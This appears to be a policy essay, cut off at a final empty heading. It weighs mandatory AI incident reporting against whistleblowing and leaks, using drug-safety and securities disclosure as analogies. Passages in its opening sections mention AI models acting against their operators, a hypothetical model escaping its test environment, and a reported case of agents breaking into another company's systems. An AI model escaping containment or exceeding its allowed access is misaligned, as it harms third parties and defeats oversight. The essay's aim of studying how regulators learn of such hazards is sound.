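# Mandatory Incident and Capability Disclosure versus Insider Leaks as Sources of Knowledge about Frontier AI Hazards

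## What does a regulator need to know about frontier AI, and how can it find out?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. A hazardous model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, for instance, or it might act against the wishes of the people running it. A government that wants to learn of such a hazard while it is still inside the company has two main sources. It can legally require the company to report incidents and disclose what its models can do, or it can hear from an employee who goes to an authority or talks to a journalist. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws based on the company's duty to report. Regulators of medicines and stock markets have used both sources for decades, and both sources have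 a record of missing problems.

### Why the developer knows more

Developers often use a model inside the company before any outsider can use it, a practice called internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model. Outsiders know about its internal use because Anthropic reported that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and made the company's staff about four times as productive on average.

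If the company had kept quiet, little else would have revealed the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that a public model produces signals whatever its developer discloses, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals study it. A model that only employees use produces none of these signals. It may also be more dangerous than the public version. Developers often keep "helpful-only" variants for research, which comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Internal models also keep changing, because no customer needs a stable version, so an accurate description can be out of date within two months.

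The evaluation results, the logs of model activity and the records of near misses all stay with the company. Charnock and colleagues would also like developers to report how long models work without a human steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, but this information stays with the company too. Under the California and New York laws, the regulator receives a quarterly summary of the company's own assessment of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that this summary need not include the evaluation data or the raw incident logs, and that neither law sets up an independent way to check it. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. A power to demand documents doesn't help much here, because an official has to know that a model exists before asking about it.

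Companies have some legitimate reasons to withhold information. Disclosing the share of computing power that goes to internal models would reveal strategy to competitors, and disclosing details of safeguards would help people evade them. Charnock and colleagues think that publishing redacted summaries and sending the sensitive parts to regulators over secure channels would address most of these concerns. Companies also have less legitimate reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, describes how tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns that stressed doubt.

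Developers don't always have the information advantage, though. The same experts argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology, and developers may never hear about harm that happens far downstream, in somebody's workplace or home. A regulator could learn about that kind of harm from many people, but almost nobody except the company and its staff can tell it about something that happens inside the company before release.

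### Harm, near misses and capabilities

A regulator may want to know about harm that has happened, near misses, or capabilities that make future harm possible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. They distinguish incidents from hazards, the underlying conditions that make an incident possible. A dangerous capability, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software, is a hazard in this sense. If a model uses such a flaw to try to get out of its test environment and a monitor stops it, that is a near miss. If it gets out and breaks into somebody else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, harm has happened.

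Harm is the easiest of these to establish, but it is the last to appear. Near misses come earlier and, at least in medicine, are far more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm. No one knows whether a similar ratio holds for AI, and finding out would require counting near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking them. Part of the problem is how incidents are defined. The EU's legal definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on volunteers, also accepts "near harm".

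Unlike an incident, a capability involves no event that could trigger a reporting deadline, so someone has to choose when disclosure is due: on a calendar date, at a certain test score, at the start of internal use, or at release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argues for an early point. Its post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, because a model could be stolen or misused by staff before release. But early disclosure brings uncertainty, since a test result shows what a model did under test conditions, and people can disagree about what it implies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to implement California's law, describes the resulting dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in poor rules if they act too soon and leave society exposed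 if they wait.

### Six routes to the regulator

Knowledge of a capability, a near miss or a harm can reach a government in six ways.

- Mandatory report. The law defines what counts, and the company must send it in by a deadline.
- Voluntary disclosure. The company publishes or hands over something that no law demands. It chooses the subject, the wording and the moment.
- Report by a victim. A person whom the system harmed complains, though seldom to a government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time.
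- Outside investigator. Independent experts examine the models or the company's records. From February 2026 four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot, and it depended on the companies' willingness to take part.
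- Whistleblower to an authority. An insider reports a hazard or wrongdoing to an official body.
- Leak to the press. An insider passes internal information to a journalist, and the regulator reads about it with everyone else.

Volunteers currently do most of the work of collecting AI incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They can collect only what one of these routes has already made public.

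A regulator learns of more incidents when reports can reach it by several routes. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, which estimated that 91% of them reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that others had already filed. There is little reason to expect as high a share for AI incidents. A bird strike often leaves a dent, and pilots, mechanics and controllers can all report it to different people. The only witnesses to strange behavior in a developer's internal test may be a few colleagues with the same manager.

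### Whistleblowing and leaking

People use "leaker" and "whistleblower" loosely, and even specialists are inconsistent. The Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, describes a leaker as an anonymous source who discloses unauthorised information about an organisation's inner workings, and a whistleblower as a worker who reveals serious wrongdoing or abuse of public trust. Veeneman's *Leaking vs. Whistleblowing* reports these definitions, along with a complaint from one of the group's directors that "leaker" is a slur that robs whistleblowers of their moral standing. Yet the group's list of ways to blow the whistle, reproduced in Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector*, includes leaking evidence of wrongdoing to the media.

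Most of the confusion between whistleblowing and leaking clears up if one separates what is disclosed from whether the disclosure was authorised. A disclosure is whistleblowing if a member of an organisation exposes a hazard or wrongdoing in it, and a leak if nobody authorised it. An engineer who gives a reporter proof that the company hid an alarming test result is doing both. Sending the same proof to a regulator through a channel that the law provides is whistleblowing but not, in the usual sense, leaking. An employee who tells a reporter the next model's launch date without permission is only leaking.

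The distinction has legal consequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that whistleblower protections, meaning laws against retaliation, tend to apply only when the disclosure concerns a qualifying subject and the employee has followed the set procedure. Brian Martin, who has written widely on the suppression of dissent, thinks official protection often fails and workers would do better to learn how to blow the whistle anonymously, which Martin equates with leaking in the public interest.

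The channel matters to a regulator because officials who receive a report directly can ask follow-up questions, request documents and keep the matter confidential while they investigate. From a newspaper they get only what a journalist could confirm and chose to print, though front-page coverage makes it harder for a slow agency to do nothing. The same person may well try several channels in turn. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that half of their whistleblowers first spoke up inside the organisation, while over 80% made their last report to someone outside it. Their sample is small and consists of well-known cases in which the whistleblower eventually got through, so it excludes people who tried once, internally, and gave up.

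### Four ways to measure a route

The share of events caught is the most obvious measure and the hardest to obtain, because it requires an independent count of all the events. The share missed is the underreporting rate. The inspector general of the US health department has made such a count for hospitals. Investigators first identified cases of patient harm themselves and then, for HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, checked whether the hospitals' own systems contained them. Nobody outside a frontier developer could do the same today without access to its logs.

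Delay is the time between when the company learns of an event and when the regulator does. This measure excludes any time before the company noticed the event, so it can make a company with poor monitoring look better than it is.

Completeness is how much of the relevant information reaches the regulator. More complete reports often take longer, so Wei and Heim suggest reporting severe AI incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details and investigation results later.

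The last question is whether anyone can check the content. A quarterly summary may arrive on time and cover every heading but give the reader no way to tell whether it is true. An expert could test a leaked log file against other records, even if it covers only one afternoon.

### The chain from event to action

Before a report does any good, somebody has to notice the event, judge it reportable and report it, and then somebody at the agency has to read the report and act on it. Losses at each step compound. If each step lets through 80% of what reaches it, then out of 100 events that a regulator ought to hear about, people notice 80, judge 64 reportable and report 51, and the agency acts on 41. Most of the events are lost even though each step works fairly well, and perfecting any one step would only raise the number acted on to 51.

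Hospitals do worse than this. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the inspector general traced 266 harm events and found 49% of them missing from the hospitals' systems, with another 16% unclear. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, so the problem was more that staff misjudged events than that they failed to notice them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examines the 94 events that the hospitals did record. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported 5. If hospitals record legally reportable events at the same rate as other harm, only about 12% to 17% of reportable events reached an outside body. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even a rough figure this low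 is sobering for an industry with decades of practice at reporting.

AI developers face the same steps with less practice. Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The company then decides whether an incident must be reported, and it can read a vague definition in its own favour. In data security, Wei and Heim note, some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Reading the reports also costs the regulator money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* puts the estimated cost of running the US government's mandatory cyber-incident reporting in the billions of dollars over ten years.

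Whistleblowing can also fail at several points. Kwon and Casper point out that an insider has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their career, and that an understaffed agency can neglect a tip as easily as a company's report. An employee can disclose an event that management judged unreportable or decided to withhold, but neither company reports nor whistleblowers can reveal an event that nobody in the company noticed.

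## How does drug-safety reporting work, and how much does it miss?

Governments have required drug companies to report harm for more than sixty years, long enough for researchers to measure what the reports leave out. The system grew out of the disaster caused by thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness in the late 1950s. It caused malformed limbs and other defects in around 10,000 children before its makers withdrew it from most countries in late 1961. Few countries had any way of gathering doctors' suspicions at the time. A few doctors, notably Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, found the link because they noticed several cases of a malformation that most doctors never see. In 1962 the US Congress made drug companies report adverse events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in 1964 Britain started its Yellow Card scheme,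 through which doctors could report any reaction they suspected.

### What companies must report

An adverse event is a harmful medical event after use of a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. American doctors and patients may report one but don't have to. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company that holds the drug's approval to review information from any foreign or domestic source. The company must report any event that is both serious and unexpected to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first hearing of it.

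An adverse event is "serious" if it involves death, immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it needs treatment to prevent one of these. It is "unexpected" if the drug's label doesn't list it or lists only a milder form. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. Most other adverse events go into periodic reports, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that.

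The threshold for reporting is deliberately low. The US definition covers any adverse event associated with the drug, "whether or not considered drug related", and a company can file a report while denying that its product caused harm. For formal studies, the 15-day reporting duty applies only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause. The threshold is low because a doctor with a single patient can rarely tell whether the drug or the illness was to blame, and if everyone waited for proof before reporting, there would be too few reports to establish the cause.

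The rule excludes most near misses. An event does not count as life-threatening if it would have killed the patient only in a more severe form.

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets similar deadlines. Companies have 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction anywhere in the world, even one already on the label, and 90 days to report a non-serious one inside the Union. They may not refuse to consider a report because it came from a patient. Unlike the American wording, the European wording requires someone to suspect the drug. This small difference later caused trouble for one large manufacturer.

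Europe's drug-safety database, EudraVigilance, received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The FDA has handled about 6 million a year, on products ranging from vaccines to pet food, in seven databases that cost around $37 million a year to run. In March 2026 it began merging them into one system that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the change does not alter the duty to submit reports. The FDA also plans to use the new system to manage whistleblower submissions, a regulator's other main source of inside knowledge.

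### How reports become a signal

Nobody can find patterns by reading millions of reports, so regulators use computers to search for combinations of drug and event that are reported more often than expected. A combination that deserves further investigation is called a signal. One common screening measure, the reporting odds ratio, needs only four numbers. Here is an invented example for a drug X and liver failure.

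| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of any other event |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 995,000 |

Among the reports on drug X, the odds of liver failure are 30 to 970, or about 0.031. For all other drugs, they are 5,000 to 995,000, or about 0.005. Dividing the first by the second gives a reporting odds ratio of 6.2, so liver failure makes up a much larger share of the reports on drug X than of the reports on other drugs.

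Chance could produce a high ratio, especially when there are few reports, so analysts also calculate a margin of error. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is the square root of 1/30 + 1/970 + 1/5,000 + 1/995,000, or about 0.19. That gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 8.9. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smallest count, the 30 reports. A typical rule flags a combination if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, and drug X easily meets both conditions.

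Human assessors then read the individual cases and look for other explanations. The American report form has a place to record whether the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it came back when the patient started again, which is about as close to an experiment as a single case can get. Most potential signals aren't confirmed. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones, 27 of which had come from national regulators. About 85% of the 60 rested partly on EudraVigilance data. There was roughly one confirmed signal for every 30,000 reports.

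### The missing denominator

A reporting odds ratio of 6.2 does not mean that drug X makes liver failure six times as likely. Calculating the risk requires knowing how many people took the drug and how many of them had liver failure, and the database contains neither number. Thirty reports would be alarming if 10,000 people had taken the drug, but perhaps unremarkable if 10 million had. The FDA warns that users cannot use its drug database to estimate how often a reaction occurs. It gives a similar warning for device reports in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

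Because the ratio compares reports only with other reports, it can miss real harm. A drug that doubled the risk of every kind of illness would generate many reports in the usual proportions, so its ratios would all stay near 1. Publicity can also make a drug look more dangerous than it is, as other FDA guidance acknowledges. If a newspaper story prompted doctors to send in twice as many liver reports about drug X, the ratio would double to about 12 even if no more patients were harmed.

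Late reports also delay signals, because the calculation can use only reports that have arrived. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* tested this with real FDA reports by recalculating when each signal would have appeared if every report had arrived 15 days after the patient fell ill. The signal linking rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, to a known form of muscle breakdown would have appeared within a month of the drug's release instead of after five to seven months. For at least one reaction that nobody knew about at release, the wait would have fallen from 18–20 months to 9–11. Some of the delay came before any company knew of the case, so faster reporting by companies could have removed only part of it.

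### How much clinicians leave out

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions in a hospital or general practice. What they found could be compared with what had reached the official reporting system, and the median underreporting rate was 94%.

Even serious reactions usually went unreported. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for the more serious ones. In 19 studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

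Under-reporting varied between studies, from 82% to 98% in the middle half of them, so the share of reactions reported ranged from 2% to 18%. A regulator therefore can't rely on the 94% figure and multiply its reports by 17 to get the true total. The studies are also at least two decades old, and they measure reporting by doctors and other clinicians, most of it voluntary. They don't show how often a company fails to pass on a report it has received.

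Newer work suggests that clinicians still underreport adverse events. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about medical devices. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from slightly different groups of surveys, and results varied widely between surveys. Still, they suggest that fewer than half of the people who see such an event ever report any. The share of events reported must be lower still, since someone who reported one event out of ten counts as a reporter.

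Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras reviewed the reasons for underreporting in 2009. Many clinicians believed that only severe reactions needed reporting, or that they had to be sure the drug was responsible. Others were too busy, feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion, or thought that one case could not add to medical knowledge. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, an update by García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), still describes underreporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems.

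Some of these reasons are mistakes about the rules. Regulators required only suspicion so that doctors wouldn't have to determine the cause, but many doctors tried to determine it anyway. As a result, much of the reporting system operates with a higher threshold than the official one.

### How late manufacturers are

Companies matter so much because most reports pass through them. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* found that health professionals were the original source of 49% of the 32.8 million reports in the FDA's drug database in March 2026, and consumers were the source of 48%. But these people usually tell the manufacturer. In 2013, only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports went straight to the FDA, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015).

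Andrews describes a study by Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, who checked more than 1.6 million reports from drug companies between 2004 and 2014 against the 15-day limit. About 90% arrived on time. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late. Of these, 6.4% took 16 to 90 days and almost 6% took longer, compared with 5.2% and 4% of reports without a death. The researchers could see no practical reason for delays of several months, since the FDA asks companies only to pass on the raw information and doesn't expect them to judge what caused the event or even whether the report is accurate. They also think their figures understate late reporting, because a company can escape the deadline by classing an event as less than serious or by misstating the day it heard about it. The FDA has sent warning letters about both practices.

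The record for medical devices is somewhat worse, though device makers usually have 30 days to report. Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million device reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, which is 14% of all the reports, or 16% of those with usable dates. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a higher figure, over 1.2 million, because it includes 685,094 reports with missing or impossible dates, which may or may not have been late.

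Device makers did not show the drug companies' pattern with deaths. By the study's counts, about 7% of death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. However, according to MedTech Dive, reports often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, which makes the low figure for deaths less reassuring. The share of late reports rose with the device's risk class, from 6.9% for the lowest to 22.4% for the highest.

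Three of the 3,028 manufacturers in the study accounted for 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1%. Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its on-time reports arrived steadily throughout the period, but its late ones all arrived in the month the company recalled the device.

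Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies were late. Some may have withheld bad news, and others may have been checking facts. BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, and that it had not held back customer complaints. If so, a quarter of the late reports in the study came from a company that did not recognise events in its own files until inspectors prompted a search. This differs from concealment, but it leaves the regulator just as uninformed until the reports arrive.

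### What the late-reporting studies cannot see

Both studies measure delay only in reports that eventually arrived, a limitation that matters more than any of their percentages. Neither dataset includes reports that companies never sent, and someone has to search actively to find those.

FDA inspectors visited the American arm of Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, in January and February 2025. *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), the FDA's warning letter, reports that the company's written procedure allowed staff to reject a report if the person reporting thought the drug was not to blame. One consumer had a disabling stroke while taking liraglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, and the company rejected the case because the consumer said the two were unrelated. Although the company's own analysis noted that this exclusion was consistent with foreign rules, it was inconsistent with the American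 rule.

Other reports were lost or delayed in more ordinary ways. Staff and contractors rejected a report of a man's death because it supposedly had no patient identifier, but inspectors found one in the original documents. The company closed the case of another death without reporting it because the caller had not consented to follow-up questions. A physician told a company representative that a patient on semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic, had died by suicide, and the FDA still had no report of it when it sent the letter in March 2026. A report of suicidal thoughts waited for medical review and reached the FDA after 58 days. According to BioSpace's *Novo hit with FDA warning letter for unreported Ozempic safety signals*, some reports were more than 800 days late.

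This case shows that a definition in a company's internal manual can remove a whole category of events from a regulator's view, and a statistician studying the FDA's database would have had no way of noticing. The drugs may not have caused the deaths or the stroke, and the letter does not accuse anyone of hiding them on purpose. The company discovered part of the problem itself in April 2024, and it closed its internal investigation that December without confirming that all the missing reports had been submitted.

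Journalists have found similar gaps. In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because their foam was breaking down. An investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

Penalties for late reporting have been weak. The editor of the journal that published the 2015 drug study complained in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to report, but this would take the medicine away from patients who need it. Even in its letter to Novo Nordisk, the agency asked the company to contact it before doing anything that might cause a shortage.

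### What a leaky system still catches

A system that misses most events can still work, partly because the odds ratio doesn't change when all events are under-reported at the same rate. Suppose that clinicians report only 6% of everything. The 30 reported liver failures on drug X then represent 500 real ones, and the numbers in the other three cells of the table grow by the same factor. With complete reporting, the ratio would still be 6.2. The regulator loses only precision, because the confidence interval is 4.3 to 8.9 instead of 5.6 to 6.7.

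Some kinds of uneven reporting don't affect the ratio. Doctors may report new drugs more than old ones, or liver failure more than headaches, but differences like these multiply a whole row or column of the table and cancel out. The ratio becomes misleading when the uneven reporting is specific to one combination of drug and event. If doctors assumed that alcohol had caused the liver failures on drug X, and so sent in only 5 of those 30 reports, the ratio would fall to 1.0 and the signal would vanish.

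So the system is good at finding reactions that are rare, striking and hard to explain in any other way, such as the harm thalidomide caused. If a drug causes 100 cases of an unusual liver disease, and each case independently has a 6% chance of being reported, there is a 94% chance of at least three reports. Three may be enough to start an investigation if hardly anyone gets the disease otherwise.

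Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999, mostly to people with arthritis, and withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one would seldom suspect the painkiller. In the trial that led to the withdrawal, known as APPROVe, people with a history of colon polyps took either rofecoxib or a placebo. Serious clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on the placebo. At those rates, a doctor with twenty such patients would see one event about every six years without the drug and one about every three years with it. No doctor could notice that difference, so doctors would have had no reason to report the drug.

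Because millions of patients took rofecoxib, the same difference did widespread harm. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They used the medical records of a large Californian health system, which showed both who had fallen ill and how many people had taken the drug. Spontaneous reports don't provide that second number. In an editorial on the device study, researchers argue for more of this active surveillance, which uses data from routine care instead of waiting for someone to file a report.

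Better reporting by doctors would not have solved the whole problem, though, because a regulator can take years to decide what a worrying result means, even when the company hands it over on time. The FDA had an early warning from another Merck trial, VIGOR, which in 2000 found heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. Rofecoxib's label did not carry the finding until 2002, and the drug stayed on sale for two more years.

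### How far the analogy with AI goes

Several of these lessons apply directly to AI. An AI developer will seldom be able to prove within a few days why a model did something alarming, so a rule that waits for a proven cause would produce few early reports. As at Novo Nordisk, someone at the developer will write the internal procedure for deciding whether each case meets the legal definition. Because late device reports were so concentrated, an average across companies is a poor guide to the worst of them. With only a handful of frontier developers, one careless company could account for most of what goes unreported.

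The statistics carry over to AI much less well. Disproportionality analysis depends on thousands of reports sorted into the same categories, and drug regulators have a standard medical dictionary for sorting them. Cases of liver failure are also much alike wherever they occur. The frontier AI incidents that worry governments most are few and unlike one another, and the product itself may change between incidents. Nobody can calculate a useful odds ratio from the first case of a model breaking out of its test environment. Officials would have to investigate that case in depth, much as they would a plane crash.

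This makes underreporting a much bigger problem. When doctors report 6% of 100 similar reactions, the regulator can still learn about the reaction from the six reports it receives. If an event happens only once and has the same 6% chance of being reported, there is a 94% chance that the regulator learns nothing about it. AI developers have lawyers, logs and a legal duty that most doctors lack, so there is no particular reason to expect 94% underreporting from them. But a regulator would need them to report far more reliably than doctors do, because it would have no second or third case to learn from.

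Drug reporting also starts with people who don't work for the manufacturer. A patient who has a stroke goes to a hospital, where a doctor with no stake in the drug's sales can report it directly to the FDA. Even if the doctor tells the company instead, there is a record of the event outside the company. When only a developer's employees use a model, an incident seldom leaves an outside record. The closest equivalent to the independent doctor is an employee, who depends on the company for a salary. To guard against this kind of dependence, the FDA also requires drug companies to keep their raw records of adverse events for ten years, and its inspectors can compare these with what the companies reported.

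Harm to the public from a released chatbot is closer to the drug case. Many people use the same product, similar harms may recur, and relatives, doctors and teachers can notice them independently. Such harms could also be as hard to spot as rofecoxib's. If a chatbot slightly raised the risk of a mental health crisis among already vulnerable people, each crisis would seem to have an obvious explanation, and few people would think to report the software. But AI developers, unlike drug companies, can count how many people used a model, how often and for what. A regulator with access to those records could work out how often some kinds of failure occur, which the FDA has never been able to do from its reports.

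## How does securities disclosure work, and do companies comply?

In one respect, securities disclosure is a closer parallel to frontier AI than drug safety is, because often no outsider sees the problem as a patient's doctor can. People inside a company discover false accounts or a break-in to its computers, and outsiders may hear nothing until an insider tells them. After the stock market crash of 1929, the US Congress made companies with publicly traded shares tell investors about their affairs, and in 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules. Economists have since found ways to estimate how much companies leave out.

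### What companies must file

Before selling shares to the public for the first time, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which describes its business, finances and main risks. After that it files an annual report (Form 10-K) and a shorter report (Form 10-Q) for each of the first three quarters of its fiscal year. The quarterly reports may not last, as Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions a separate SEC proposal for half-yearly reporting.

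Companies must report some news sooner, by filing Form 8-K within four business days of any event on a fixed list, which includes bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive and the discovery that earlier accounts are unreliable. Other bad news can usually wait for the next periodic report. Large companies have 40 days to file after the end of a quarter and 60 days after the end of the year, so news from the first day of the final quarter can take about 150 days to appear.

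The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each periodic report, and they commit a crime if they knowingly certify a false one. An outside accounting firm audits the annual accounts and, at larger companies, the internal controls behind them, but it doesn't verify what the company writes about its risks. The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact, as well as omissions of material fact that make the company's other statements misleading. The SEC and shareholders can sue a company for misleading investors, and the SEC also pays insiders for useful tips.

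Silence alone doesn't break Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders sued the owner of a fuel-storage business for not mentioning an approaching limit on high-sulphur fuel. The Supreme Court held that shareholders could sue under this rule over an omission only if the omission made the company's statements misleading.

### When a fact is material

Almost all of these duties apply only to "material" facts. The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders should have been told before voting on a takeover. An omitted fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important", meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a lower standard that would have covered any fact a shareholder *might*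 find important, because it feared that companies worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information".

This definition is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them, and shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price the buyer later paid. The Court ruled that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

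Suppose a company worth $20 billion finds signs that intruders have copied its customer records. It thinks there is a 10% chance that they did, in which case fines, lawsuits and lost customers would cost $4 billion. The expected loss is $400 million, or 2% of the company's value, and most investors would want to know. At a company worth $1 trillion, the same expected loss would be 0.04% of its value, and few investors would care. The Court set no percentage at which a fact becomes material. The company also estimates the probability itself. If its lawyers can argue the 10% down to 2%, the expected loss at the smaller company falls to 0.4% of its value, and no outsider has the evidence to dispute the lower estimate.

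### The cyber incident rule

The closest precedent for reporting AI incidents is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which since December 2023 has required companies to disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of any material cybersecurity incident. A company must file within four business days of judging the incident material (DLA Piper, *The Future of the SEC’s Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*, 2025). It must make that judgement "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the rule sets no number of days. A company that reasonably takes three weeks to decide can therefore file almost four weeks after the discovery and still be on time. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can postpone disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety.

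Many of the first companies to file under Item 1.05 did so before they knew whether the incident was material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that Russian state hackers had read senior staff's email, and that the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. UnitedHealth filed about a day after it discovered the February 2024 attack on its payments business, Change Healthcare. UnitedHealth blamed a suspected state-backed group and had not determined that the attack was likely to be material. The attackers turned out to be a criminal ransomware gang, and the attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion that year. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material and to report others under a different heading. That makes the filings easier for investors to interpret but removes a reason to file early, because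 filing under the other heading is voluntary.

The SEC has also pursued companies that understated their breaches, relying on older rules about misleading statements. Yahoo's security staff knew in December 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company did not tell the public until September 2016. Until then, its reports to investors described data breaches only as a possibility. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies that hackers had breached through SolarWinds software. Unisys had described the risk of such attacks as hypothetical after hackers had stolen gigabytes of its data. Avaya had disclosed that the hackers read a "limited number" of emails, but not that they also accessed at least 145 files. The four companies' penalties ranged from $990,000 to $4 million.

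These cases have become harder to bring. The SEC sued SolarWinds itself in 2023, but a judge dismissed most of the case the following year, including the claim that the company's first reports of the attack had misled investors. The judge thought that claim relied on hindsight. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

Item 1.05 may not last either. On 22 May 2025 a group of American and international banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind it. They argued that public filings conflict with confidential reporting to the agencies that protect critical infrastructure, and that extortionists exploit the rule. The second argument had some basis. In November 2023 a ransomware gang reported MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, to the SEC for failing to file, although the rule had not yet taken effect. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects responses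 to the petition, and the rule still appears to be in force in late 2026.

### Cyberattacks that companies withheld

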